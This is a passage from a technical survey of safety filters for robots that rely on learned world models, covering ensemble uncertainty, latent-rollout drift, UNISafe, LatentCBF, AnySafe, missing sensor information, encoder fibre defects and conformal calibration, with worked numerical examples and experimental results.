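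The training penalises the added network with a *proper scoring rule*, under which the average penalty is lowest when the stated probability matches the true one. One such rule is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the prediction was accurate enough and 0 if not. If predictions of a certain kind are accurate 70% of the time, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21. An overconfident 1 gives 0.30, and an overcautious 0.5 gives 0.25.

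Mei and colleagues trained C3 on recordings of robot arms handling objects and report that its confidence was well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of predictions made with 0.8 confidence were accurate. They also report that C3 detected unfamiliar conditions in tests with a real robot arm. A map of this kind suits video models because their errors are often confined to small parts of the image.

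The map can't be converted directly into a margin, because it describes errors in the latent image and a controller would need the error in a physical distance, such as that between a gripper and a glass. High confidence in each part of the image also doesn't imply high confidence in the whole. If 100 parts each have a 99% chance of being accurate and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are accurate is only 37%. Calibration is also an average, so confidence estimates can be well calibrated across a dataset but poorly calibrated for a rare type of contact.

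### Latent rollouts that drift back to familiar states

Ensemble disagreement can be misleading when a model predicts latent states. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) examined the recurrent state-space model used in Dreamer, a family of algorithms that train a policy on a world model's predictions. They trained five models on each of four simulated tasks, such as running and hopping, and gave each model an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state. They started 50-step rollouts from the states with the lowest and highest disagreement. To measure the real error, they converted the latent states into body positions and compared these with the positions from a simulator that carried out the same actions.

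In the rollouts from familiar states, the disagreement stayed low throughout while the position error grew. In the rollouts from unfamiliar states, the disagreement started high but soon fell to the same low level, while the error kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an *attractor* effect, in which the model's predictions drift towards latent states that were common in training. A driving model with this flaw might start from a skid and, a few steps later, predict an ordinary stop on a dry road.

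The bound on accumulated error, E_{h+1} ≤ e + L E_h, helps explain why the ensemble does not detect this. In the bound, e is the model's one-step error at the state the real plant has reached, but the ensemble measures disagreement at the state the model has predicted. Once the two states differ, low disagreement only means that the networks make similar predictions from the wrong state. Models that predict physical quantities tend to fail more visibly, because their errors usually carry the rollout into unfamiliar regions where disagreement rises.

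The latent models also consistently predicted higher rewards than the simulator produced, but their reward predictions were accurate when they received a new image at every step. Berger and colleagues did not compute safety margins, but if the familiar states are also the safe ones, the same drift would inflate V. This matters for filters such as UNISafe, which uses ensemble disagreement in a latent world model to detect unfamiliar conditions.

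The evidence for the attractor itself is tentative because it comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, which Berger and colleagues describe as qualitative, and from two versions of one architecture. They also chose the unfamiliar starting states for their high disagreement, so some of the later fall in disagreement may result from that selection. But it cannot explain why the error grew in rollouts that started from familiar states, without any rise in disagreement.

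Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve the problem and that the latent model itself may have to change. In the meantime, engineers can measure the accumulated error with a conformal score from full 50-step rollouts. This score would include the drift because it compares predicted positions with recorded ones. However, it would give the controller a single threshold for all rollouts, with no warning that a particular one has started to drift.

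## Safety filters built on world models learned from images

A *latent safety filter* learns a safety limit from labelled images and the dynamics from recordings of the robot. This is useful when both are hard to write by hand. For example, nobody has a formula for how close a robot arm is to spilling a bag of sweets, as engineers do for the distance to a wall. A full description of the state would include the position of every sweet and every fold in the bag, and the arm's cameras show only part of this. A model of how sweets slide inside a soft bag would be just as hard to write. But a person can tell from a photograph whether any sweets have spilled, so people can label the images that the filter learns from.

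### Learning the limit from labels

In the latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues, the encoder of a latent world model turns camera images and the robot's own position readings into a latent state z. A classifier returns a positive number if z comes from a safe scene and a negative number if it comes from a failure, and this number serves as the margin function *l*. A value network estimates the recoverable margin V, and a backup policy chooses actions that keep V as high as possible.

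Training penalises the classifier for scoring a safe image below a small positive number δ or a failure image above −δ. Beyond those values the penalty is zero, so the classifier can't learn from the labels how much safer one safe scene is than another.

V has to satisfy the discounted value equation, with latent states in place of true ones. A latent state can contain hundreds of numbers, too many to solve the equation on a grid, so Nakamura and colleagues train the value network by reinforcement learning. It learns from *imagined rollouts*, which are sequences of latent states that the world model predicts. The computer encodes a recorded image, tries out actions in the model, and adjusts the value network until the two sides of the equation roughly agree. The robot doesn't have to spill anything during this training, but the recordings must already include some spills, because otherwise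 the world model can't predict them.

While the robot is working, the filter evaluates V at the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If V is not above a small threshold, the filter switches to the backup policy. The threshold for the robot arm was 0.3, to allow for learning errors and delays. It has no physical unit because the classifier's output has none.

### Comparison with an exact solution

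There is no exact V for spilling sweets, so Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a problem that can be solved on a grid. A simulated vehicle drives at a constant 1 m/s, turns at up to 72 degrees per second, and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The true state has three variables, two for position and one for heading. The filter received the heading and a 128 × 128 pixel image. Its world model learned from 2,000 trajectories of random steering and used a latent state of 544 numbers. Imagined rollouts lasted 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds, to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data.

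For comparison, the researchers trained another filter with the same learning algorithm but gave it the true state, dynamics and margin function. Any loss of quality in the image-based filter should therefore come from the learned world model.

| | Filter with the true state | Filter with images |
|---|---|---|
| Safe states classified as safe | 77.1% | 75.9% |
| Unsafe states classified as unsafe | 20.9% | 21.7% |
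| Safe states classified as unsafe | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe states classified as safe | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| F1 score | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Recoverable starts where the backup policy avoided the obstacle | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect classifier and weights false positives and false negatives equally. For safety, classifying an unsafe state as safe is the more dangerous error. The image-based filter made fewer of these errors, but its backup policy was slightly worse.

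These results depend on thorough data coverage, which random steering provided by taking the vehicle almost everywhere. When Nakamura and colleagues removed all right turns from the data, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. The filter became too cautious because the missing data showed a way to escape.

### Toppling blocks and spilling sweets

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, the classifier returned a negative value only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they had just begun to tip. The filter had thus learned from images alone to distinguish the current margin from the recoverable margin.

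Over 50 starting positions, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% and raised successful lifts from 64% to 80%. Nakamura and colleagues also tested SQRL, which estimates the risk of a future failure and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. SQRL still allowed failures in 28% of runs with a threshold of 0.1. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced failures to 22% but left 70% of runs unfinished.

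The trials with a real robot arm used an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets. When a human operator grasped the closed end of the bag and pulled up sharply, the filter overrode the movement. It slowed the operator down when the bag swung from side to side, and it didn't intervene when the operator lifted the bag by its open end.

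The researchers then used the filter to supervise a policy trained on bad demonstrations, in which people lifted the bag by its closed end with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. On an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, a fall of 63.6%. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The sample is small, but if the filter had no effect, a gap this wide would occur in only about 3% of such experiments. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

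### When the imagination runs out of data

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy show in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* how such a filter can fail outside its data. In their example, a simulated vehicle must stay out of a rectangular area, but the training data contain no trajectory that enters it. When the world model predicts the result of driving into the rectangle, it shows the vehicle suddenly jumping to a safe place elsewhere in the image. The value network learns from such predictions, so the filter becomes too optimistic, and V stays positive even when the vehicle is about to fail.

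After the jump, the predicted state looks familiar, so checking that state would not reveal the error. The researchers' method, UNISafe, instead checks each *transition*, meaning a latent state together with an action. An ensemble of small neural networks predicts the next latent state, and each network returns a Gaussian distribution. The uncertainty u of the transition is the *Jensen-Rényi divergence* of these K distributions:

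u = H(average of the K distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

H is the Rényi entropy of order 2, −log ∫ p(z)² dz, which measures how widely a distribution p is spread. Noise that all the networks predict alike raises both terms equally and cancels out, while disagreement raises only the first term. Suppose two networks predict positions 1 cm apart. If both also predict random variation with a standard deviation of 1 cm, u is 0.12. If that standard deviation is only 0.2 cm, u is 0.69, the maximum for two networks with equal noise.

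Conformal prediction sets ε, the value of u above which a transition counts as unfamiliar. For a real robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues used 30 held-out trajectories. For each one, they found the value of u that 10% of its transitions exceeded, and they took the 28th smallest of these 30 values as ε. There is then at least a 90% chance that a new trajectory from the same source will have at least 90% of its transitions below ε. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but it doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar transitions the threshold will catch, because the calibration data contain none.

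UNISafe then adds u to the state and redefines the margin function as

*l*(z, u) = min{ *l*(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. An unfamiliar transition now has a negative margin, just like a spill, and the value equation treats the two in the same way. V becomes negative when every plan leads to a known failure or to a transition the model can't predict reliably. The backup policy can therefore steer away from unfamiliar conditions in advance, whereas a simple alarm would sound only on arrival.

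This also partly addresses the problem of latent rollouts that drift back to familiar states. V depends on the smallest margin along the whole path, so one unfamiliar transition is enough to make it negative, even if the later predictions look ordinary. But UNISafe can't detect an error that builds up gradually while the networks' predictions still agree.

The threshold has to be fairly exact. In one test, the vehicle's data contained 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures. With the calibrated ε, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

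In another test, the researchers added varying numbers of random trajectories to 1,000 trajectories that stayed out of the unsafe set. Each filter's score is its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states that it classifies correctly.

| Random trajectories added | Earlier latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
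| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.50 is no better than guessing. UNISafe's advantage disappears once the data include enough failures, which are easy to produce with a simulated vehicle but expensive with a real one.

### Plucking blocks and playing Jenga

Seo and colleagues next simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. They trained the world model on 3,000 trajectories, and each filter supervised the same task policy from 1,000 random starting positions.

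| | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Earlier latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter trained only on successes, with all failures treated as unfamiliar | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The total-uncertainty version measures the total variation in the networks' predictions, without separating disagreement from noise. It had the fewest failures, although a difference of two percentage points over 1,000 runs could be due to chance. It also left 28% of runs unfinished, compared with 8% for standard UNISafe. Which version is better depends on whether a toppled block is much worse than an abandoned attempt. Compared with the earlier latent filter, UNISafe prevented a third of the failures but raised the success rate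 by only four points, because many of the runs in which it prevented a failure were left unfinished.

UNISafe's advantage was larger with a different task policy, trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations. This policy failed in 44% of runs without a filter, 51% with the earlier filter and 15% with UNISafe, which left 28% of runs unfinished. An overconfident filter can therefore increase failures, since it may replace a workable action with a worse one.

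For the test with a real arm, the researchers collected 720 Jenga trajectories. In 150, the arm moved at random without touching the tower, in 480 it removed a block successfully, and in 90 the tower fell. They then replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse, while a filter could intervene. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the earlier filter and in 8% with UNISafe, even though the earlier filter had a higher intervention threshold to compensate for its inflated values.

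This is strong evidence that UNISafe can interrupt a dangerous sequence. But a replayed sequence doesn't adapt after an intervention, whereas a person or a policy would. All 50 sequences were dangerous, so the test couldn't measure unnecessary interventions, and the block arrangement was nearly the same throughout. A human operator also tilted and removed blocks with UNISafe active, but the researchers report that trial only qualitatively.

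If even the backup action has an uncertainty above ε, UNISafe stops the robot and a person has to take over. In the Jenga task, the robot continued when the target block had a different colour and stopped when the scene differed greatly from the training images. Stopping is a reasonable last resort for this arm, but an aircraft in flight would need a different one.

### Small corrections instead of switching

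A control barrier function, which limits how fast V may fall, would allow smaller corrections than switching to a backup policy, but Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues found that it works poorly when *l* comes from a classifier.

For example, the car might be 30 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, with brakes that deliver 8 m/s². If *l* is the distance to the wall, V is 5 m. Coasting for a tenth of a second lowers V to 3 m, while full braking keeps it at 5 m, so the filter can identify the safer action. If *l* is instead a classifier that returns 1 before the impact and −1 after it, V is 1 whether the car coasts or brakes, because it can still stop in either case. The barrier condition therefore permits every action until V drops to −1.

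The researchers prove that a gradual margin function leads to a gradual V. Let L_l and L_V be the steepest slopes of *l* and V, and let L be the sensitivity of the dynamics. If γL is less than 1, then

L_V ≤ L_l × max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL) }

This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that a steep *l* always produces a steep V. With γ = 0.99, it applies only to plants that amplify deviations by less than about 1% per step.

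LatentCBF adds a penalty to the classifier's training that keeps the classifier's slope near a chosen value along straight lines between safe and failed latent states. The penalty requires no new labels. For a simulated vehicle, it reduced the largest jump in *l* between two steps from 1.2 to 0.17 without making the classifier less accurate. However, *l* is still not a physical distance, and a straight line between two latent states may pass through scenes that can't occur.

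Another weakness was that the value network had been trained mainly on the backup policy's actions, while a barrier filter has to evaluate actions close to those of the task policy. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues therefore took half of the training rollouts from a task policy. Without this change, the real arm moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials.

At each step, LatentCBF samples up to 7,600 actions, discards those that break the barrier condition and picks the one closest to the task policy's choice. This takes about 10 milliseconds because the value network scores each action directly. Running the world model on 30 actions took 115 milliseconds, and a 48-gigabyte graphics card ran out of memory with 50.

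The trials with the real arm included 20 runs from each of three starting positions. The switching filter and LatentCBF used the same value function, and neither allowed a spill. The table gives the share of runs in which the arm lifted the bag without spilling anything.

| How the task policy behaves from this start | No filter | Switching filter | LatentCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently unsafe | 0% | 10% | 100% |
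| Consistently safe | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sometimes safe, sometimes unsafe | 15% | 5% | 40% |
| All runs | 38% | 38% | 80% |

Without the slope penalty, the barrier filter also succeeded in only 38% of runs. In the mixed case, LatentCBF sometimes made safe corrections that pushed the arm into positions the task policy had not learned to handle, and the arm stalled in 60% of runs.

### Limits chosen while the robot is working

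Each of these filters has one fixed limit, and changing it requires new labels and a new value network. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the limit with an image at run time. For example, a robot sweeping chocolates across a table can receive a picture of chocolates in the area it has to keep clear.

The encoder turns the forbidden image into a latent state z_c. Another network, the *projector*, extracts the features that matter for the limit, such as where the objects are. The margin is the negative of the similarity between the projections of z and z_c, so it falls as the scene comes to resemble the forbidden image. During training, random images from the recordings serve as forbidden images, and the value network learns V for pairs of current and forbidden states.

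The user must also decide how much similarity counts as failure. People label pairs of images as similar or not, and conformal prediction chooses a threshold that recognises a set share of the similar pairs. In a vehicle simulation, Agrawal and colleagues labelled two images as similar if the vehicle's positions were within a cutoff distance of each other. With cutoffs of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the filtered vehicle's closest approach to the forbidden position averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, respectively. This gives the similarity score an approximate physical meaning, but the safety policy still entered the forbidden area from between 8% and 12% of safe starting states.

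AnySafe's flexibility made it somewhat less reliable at detecting unsafe states. It classified 8.2% of them as safe, averaged over 50 different forbidden images, compared with 4.1% for a filter trained on a single limit. Without the projector, it misclassified 48%, because similarity between the raw latent states poorly predicted similarity between failures.

When the researchers replayed 30 sweeping movements towards various forbidden areas on the real arm, AnySafe let the objects come closer than permitted less than 2% of the time. It also recognised a forbidden area that lay between two others, which the separate fixed filters trained for those two areas both missed. However, Agrawal and colleagues assume that the forbidden image resembles scenes in the world model's training data, and the projector needed detailed position labels. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*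 (2026) replaces the image with a written constraint and has a model judge from pictures which of two scenes is safer.

### A bag with different dynamics

Nakamura and colleagues also tested their original filter in conditions missing from its training data, which contained only red Skittles bags on a wooden table. They replayed a lift known to cause a spill. The filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from a red bag on a black cloth. It failed with plain and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With the plain M&M's, it began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it.

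The researchers suspect that the encoder correctly matched the new bags to the familiar ones, but the dynamics model kept predicting how a Skittles bag would move. An ensemble trained on the same Skittles recordings might share this error and fail to detect it. The error becomes visible only when the real bag moves differently from the predicted one. *When World Models Lie* uses such discrepancies to make a filter more cautious while it runs.

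Nakamura and colleagues caution that even an exact solution of the value equation would guarantee only that the robot will "try its hardest to avoid failure *in its representation of the world*". In practice, the world model, the classifier and the value network all have errors, and the researchers have no bound on how these errors combine. The encoder limits the guarantee further. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can share the same latent state, in which case the filter has to treat them alike.

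## Limits that the learned state leaves out

A world model can predict its own latent state perfectly and still omit the quantity that a limit depends on. Suppose an encoder keeps only a car's speed. The speed a tenth of a second from now depends on the present speed and the braking, so the model's predictions can be exact. But a car travelling at 20 m/s has the same latent state whether it is 30 m or 15 m from a wall, even though it can stop in time only from 30 m. Training for accurate latent predictions does not penalise the encoder for dropping the distance.

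A latent state can lack information either because the sensors never recorded it or because the encoder discarded it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* separates the two cases with a short argument. If two states of the plant produce the same observation, every encoder gives them the same latent state, so a better encoder can recover only what the first encoder discarded.

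### What the sensors never record

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies missing sensor information in two kitchen tasks performed by a robot arm. In one, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax gets hotter than 72 °C. A colour camera shows some melting but not the temperature. The paper calls this an *estimation gap*, because the latent state doesn't reveal whether the limit is already broken. In the other task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or filled with rice, and must not spill any. The camera shows a spill once it happens but not whether the bottle is full, so the model has a *prediction gap*.

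For each task, the researchers trained one world model on colour images alone and another with a second sensor, which was an infrared camera for the wax and a touch sensor on the gripper for the bottle. In 20 trials with the wax, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85%. For the bottle, the researchers switched the filter off and let a policy trained to spill tilt a full bottle 50 times. The colour-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for over half of the action sequences that caused one. The model with touch did so only once.

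To detect estimation gaps, Kim and colleagues measure how much an observation X reduces the uncertainty about the safety label Y:

[ H(Y) − H(Y|X) ] / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, and H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains once the observation is known. The result is 0 if the observation gives no information about safety and 1 if it fully determines the label. In practice, a simple linear classifier trained on the encoder's output gives an estimated lower bound.

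| | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.22 | 87% | 63% |
| Wax, infrared camera | 0.80 | 97% | 98% |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.96 | 99% | 99% |
| Rice, touch sensor | 0.22 | 84% | 69% |

If 87% of the images were safe, a classifier could reach the 87% accuracy for the wax by labeling every image "safe". The entropy measure shows this weakness in the accuracy figure.

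Scoring a model on current labels doesn't show how well it predicts spills. The colour camera scored 0.96 on the rice task because the labels recorded only spills that were already visible. To test prediction, the researchers ran the world model 16 steps ahead and compared the predicted labels with the real ones. Even then, the overall F1 scores for the rice task were almost the same, at 0.988 for colour alone and 0.991 with touch. The advantage of touch appeared only in the cases where the two models disagreed, and the model with touch was right in 75% of them.

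### Repairs without a new sensor on the robot

An extra sensor can help even if the robot has it only during training. For the wax task, Kim and colleagues trained a third model that received colour images but had to predict both colour and infrared images. When the filter used this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, compared with 15% of trials with the colour-only filter.

The encoder's output still removed only 0.15 of the uncertainty about the label, since training can't add information to a colour image. The improvement probably came from better predictions of what each action does. The colour-only model often predicted overheating that didn't occur, including after a lift, so its backup policy could not learn that lifting the pan was safer than leaving it.

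The filter that had infrared only in training still timed its interventions poorly. On an infrared brightness scale where 0.75 counts as failure, it intervened at 0.52 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The filter with an infrared camera intervened at 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The filter without the camera had learned which action makes the wax safer, but not how close the wax was to the limit.

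For the bottle, the researchers used conformal prediction on the 50 recorded spills to set a threshold for each model, so that the filter would allow about 12% of spilling actions. The filter blocks any action sequence whose predicted failure probability reaches the threshold, which was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, each filter let the arm pour in 14%. With an empty bottle, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours and the colour-only filter allowed 18%. Calibration made the colour-only filter about as safe as the other, but only by blocking most pours, whether the bottle was full or empty.

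### How prediction training can drop an unstable direction

An encoder can lose essential information even when the sensors record everything. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), world models that learn to predict the next latent state instead of the next image. An encoder could make this prediction trivial by giving every image the same latent state, so training includes a second term that keeps the latent states spread out. In the proof, this term is SIGReg, which pushes the latent states towards a standard Gaussian distribution.

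One of the paper's examples, in suitable coordinates, has two state variables and one action a:

u′ = 1.25u + a

s′ = 0.85s + 0.6a

Without correction, s shrinks by itself, while u grows by a quarter at every step, so a deviation of 1 cm in u becomes 87 cm in 20 steps. If the encoder keeps only s, the model can predict the next value of s without error, because it doesn't depend on u. If s has a Gaussian distribution, rescaling it to a variance of 1 also satisfies SIGReg. The training loss is then at its minimum, although the latent state contains nothing about u.

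No controller that relies on this latent state can stabilise the plant. If two runs start with the same s but different values of u, their latent states are identical, so the controller takes the same actions in both, and the difference in u grows by a quarter per step. At most one run can therefore settle. Toso and colleagues prove that, for linear plants that a controller with full information could stabilise, the latent state is sufficient for stabilisation exactly when every direction that doesn't die out by itself affects the latent state over time.

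The proof shows that such an encoder can minimise the loss, but not that training usually finds one. Training can be more likely to find one when operators keep the plant close to an unstable equilibrium, because the data then contain only small deviations in the unstable direction. In the researchers' simulation of this example, the starting values of u had a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 0.3 for s, and the latent state had room for only one number. The trained model got the unstable direction substantially wrong, and a controller built on it failed to stabilise the plant.

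### Reconstructing the actions

The proposed remedy is *endpoint inverse dynamics*. During training, an additional network receives the first and last latent states of a short sequence and must reconstruct all the actions in between. The reconstruction can succeed only if the latent state retains the directions in which those actions moved the plant.

The two-variable plant shows why the sequence needs more than one action. A single action can be recovered from s alone, as a = (s′ − 0.85s)/0.6, so reconstructing it wouldn't make the encoder keep u. With two successive actions, the first and last values of s give one equation for two unknowns, and adding u provides the second. Toso and colleagues prove for linear plants that exact reconstruction over H steps forces the encoder to keep every direction that actions can reach within H steps. For this to hold, the training actions must be varied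 enough, and the latent state must have at least as many numbers as there are action values to reconstruct. Their experiments did not require exact reconstruction.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated cart balancing a pole. They derived a linear feedback controller from each world model's behaviour near the upright position. With prediction and SIGReg, this controller failed in all ten trials, and with action reconstruction it succeeded in all ten. But two planners that searched through the model's rollouts succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials with the SIGReg models, so those models must have retained some information about how the pole falls. They lacked an accurate description of small movements around the upright position.

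The results for a simulated two-legged walker were clearer because the planner itself failed when it used either of two SIGReg models. The walker covered an average of 0.06 m and 0.66 m with those models, compared with 9.15 m with action reconstruction and 14.43 m when the planner used the simulator's true dynamics.

Action reconstruction also can't restore information that an earlier stage has removed. When the researchers used the pretrained image encoder DINOv2 unchanged, none of the training methods they tried produced a stabilising linear controller. With another pretrained encoder, iBOT, one combination succeeded in every trial. Action reconstruction also preserves information only about what actions can change, whereas many limits depend on things that actions don't affect, such as the position of an obstacle.

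### Two corrections to a latent margin

A barrier function on the latent state needs a correction for errors in the latent dynamics. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, calculate its size. Let h be the barrier function and let the controller enforce dh/dt ≥ −r h in the latent model. Let e be the largest difference between the real and predicted rates of change of the latent state, and L_h the steepest slope of h. On the real plant, the condition weakens to

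dh/dt ≥ −r h − L_h e

The right-hand side is zero at h = −L_h e/r, so h can't fall below that value if it starts above it. With a slope L_h of 1, an error e of 0.5 m/s and r = 1 per second, the correction L_h e/r is 0.5 m.

The plant is then safe if every latent state with h ≥ −L_h e/r belongs to the latent safe set. Lutkus and colleagues include a latent state in this set only if the encoder maps no unsafe plant state to it. If the encoder discards too much information, the set may be empty, and the guarantee then covers no states.

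*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) expresses this second problem as a separate margin. A *fibre* is the set of plant states that share a latent state. The *fibre defect* D is the largest amount by which the true safety value within a fibre falls below its value at a chosen reference state. If h doesn't exceed the true value at that reference state, the true value is always at least h − D, and therefore never below −(L_h e/r + D).

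Suppose the car is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and its latent state doesn't distinguish dry roads from slippery ones. The recoverable margin is 5 m on the dry road and −3.3 m on the slippery one. With the dry road as the reference, the defect is 8.3 m, so when the reported margin is 5 m, the true margin is only guaranteed to be at least −3.3 m. The model error doesn't reveal this while the car coasts, because the car moves exactly as predicted on either road.

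In some cases, no finite correction is enough. Mootz and colleagues consider a cart that balances a pole and must stay within 2 m of the centre of its track. Their encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is, so the latent predictions are exact. The researchers simulated two runs with the same initial tilt. In one, the cart started at rest in the centre, and in the other, 1.5 m away at 0.5 m/s. The carts left opposite ends of the track after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds, but the latent states, actions and prediction residuals were identical throughout, so no monitor that reads only the latent states and actions could distinguish the two runs.

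A missing variable doesn't always have such serious consequences. The defect can stay finite if the variable's deviations shrink over time, and a cautious enough margin can allow for the variable if its effect on safety has an upper limit. For linear plants, the researchers prove under some further conditions that a finite correction exists exactly when safety doesn't depend on any hidden, unstable direction. An engineer who knows the linear model can check for this dependence before training a controller.

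Mootz and colleagues also trained 60 small encoders to compress the cart and pole's four state variables into two numbers. For thirty of them, an extra training term made the cart's position recoverable from the two numbers. This reduced the median fibre defect from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends. The model error did not show which encoders were better, and was slightly larger on average for the thirty with the extra term.

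With r = 4, the combined correction left a usable safe region for 29 of those 30 encoders and for none of the 29 ordinary ones that the researchers could evaluate. With r = 1, only 3 of the 30 had such a region. These regions depend on estimates from samples, so they are not proven safe. All but one of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track in the tests, so the experiment compares how much an engineer can guarantee with the encoders, not how often they fail.

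### Counting the safe actions a filter must refuse

Computing the fibre defect requires the true state and a numerical measure of safety, which designers who work from images usually lack. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* replaces it with a count of recorded transitions, each labelled safe or hazardous. Two recorded images almost never have the same latent state, so the method groups similar latent states and actions into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions that fall in cells that also contain a hazardous one.

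Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 safe transitions and 50 hazards in three cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 0 |
| B | 250 | 10 |
| C | 50 | 40 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazards must refuse every transition in B and C, because both cells contain hazards. Those cells also contain 300 safe transitions, so the overlap is 30%. Accepting B would cut the refusals to 5% of safe transitions but let through 10 of the 50 hazards, or 20%.

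The result depends on cell size. If each cell contained a single transition, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so the measure is useful only for comparing encoders at the same resolution. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within a cell, so it may refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

### Three places to use the safety labels

The same paper compares three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A randomly placed block appears in the camera images but not in the measurements of the ball's position and velocity. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during five pushes or the braking that follows.

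In the first design, a classifier learns to predict the safety labels from the latent state of an unchanged world model. The second adds the labels to the world model's own training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the labels. This encoder compresses the images and measurements into 20 numbers instead of 192. The researchers used conformal prediction to set all three filters to accept about 2% of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

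| | Classifier on unchanged world model | Labels in world model's training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in a wall contact | 1% | 0% | 6% |

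Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of episodes ended in a wall contact and 11% in a contact with the block. The separate encoder reduced block contacts to 1% without lowering the share of goals reached. It allowed more wall contacts than the other two designs, probably in part because, in more than 60% of episodes, their filters stopped the ball before it reached a goal or a wall.

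The separate encoder also had by far the lowest overlap when the researchers used 50 or 200 groups of latent states instead of 100. But all the results come from one maze and one world model, and the first two designs had only one training run each.

The first filter accepted 1.8% of all hazards but 15% of those caused by the block. The conformal guarantee covers the average over all hazards, most of which involved walls, so the filter could meet its target while never detecting the block. Training its world model with endpoint inverse dynamics did not help because the ball's actions never move the block.

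Adding the labels to the world model's training changed little, even though its encoder received the same images as the separate encoder. The paper doesn't establish why. The separate encoder was trained only to predict safety and braking time, while the world model's encoder also had to predict its next latent state and reconstruct actions.

A separate safety encoder could recover the block because the images showed it. It could not obtain the wax's temperature from colour images, or detect rice inside an opaque bottle before any falls out. Enforcing those limits requires another sensor, or a filter that refuses many safe actions. The encoder also learns only the limits that someone has labelled. The planner in the maze still used the original latent state, so it kept proposing pushes without taking the block into account, and the filter could only brake.

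## Verifying a model and the controller that relies on it

Formal verification aims to prove something about every run that begins within a given range of starting conditions, whereas trials show only how the controller behaved in the runs that engineers made. For the car approaching a wall, an engineer might want to prove that the controller always stops it at least 0.40 m short of the wall, from any starting distance between 29 and 31 m and any starting speed between 19 and 20 m/s. A computer can prove this only for equations that model the car, so someone must show separately that the real car stays close enough to the model.

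*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, defines verification as justifying or guaranteeing that a system meets its specification. By this definition, a proof about the model is only part of verification, because the specification applies to the plant, such as a car.

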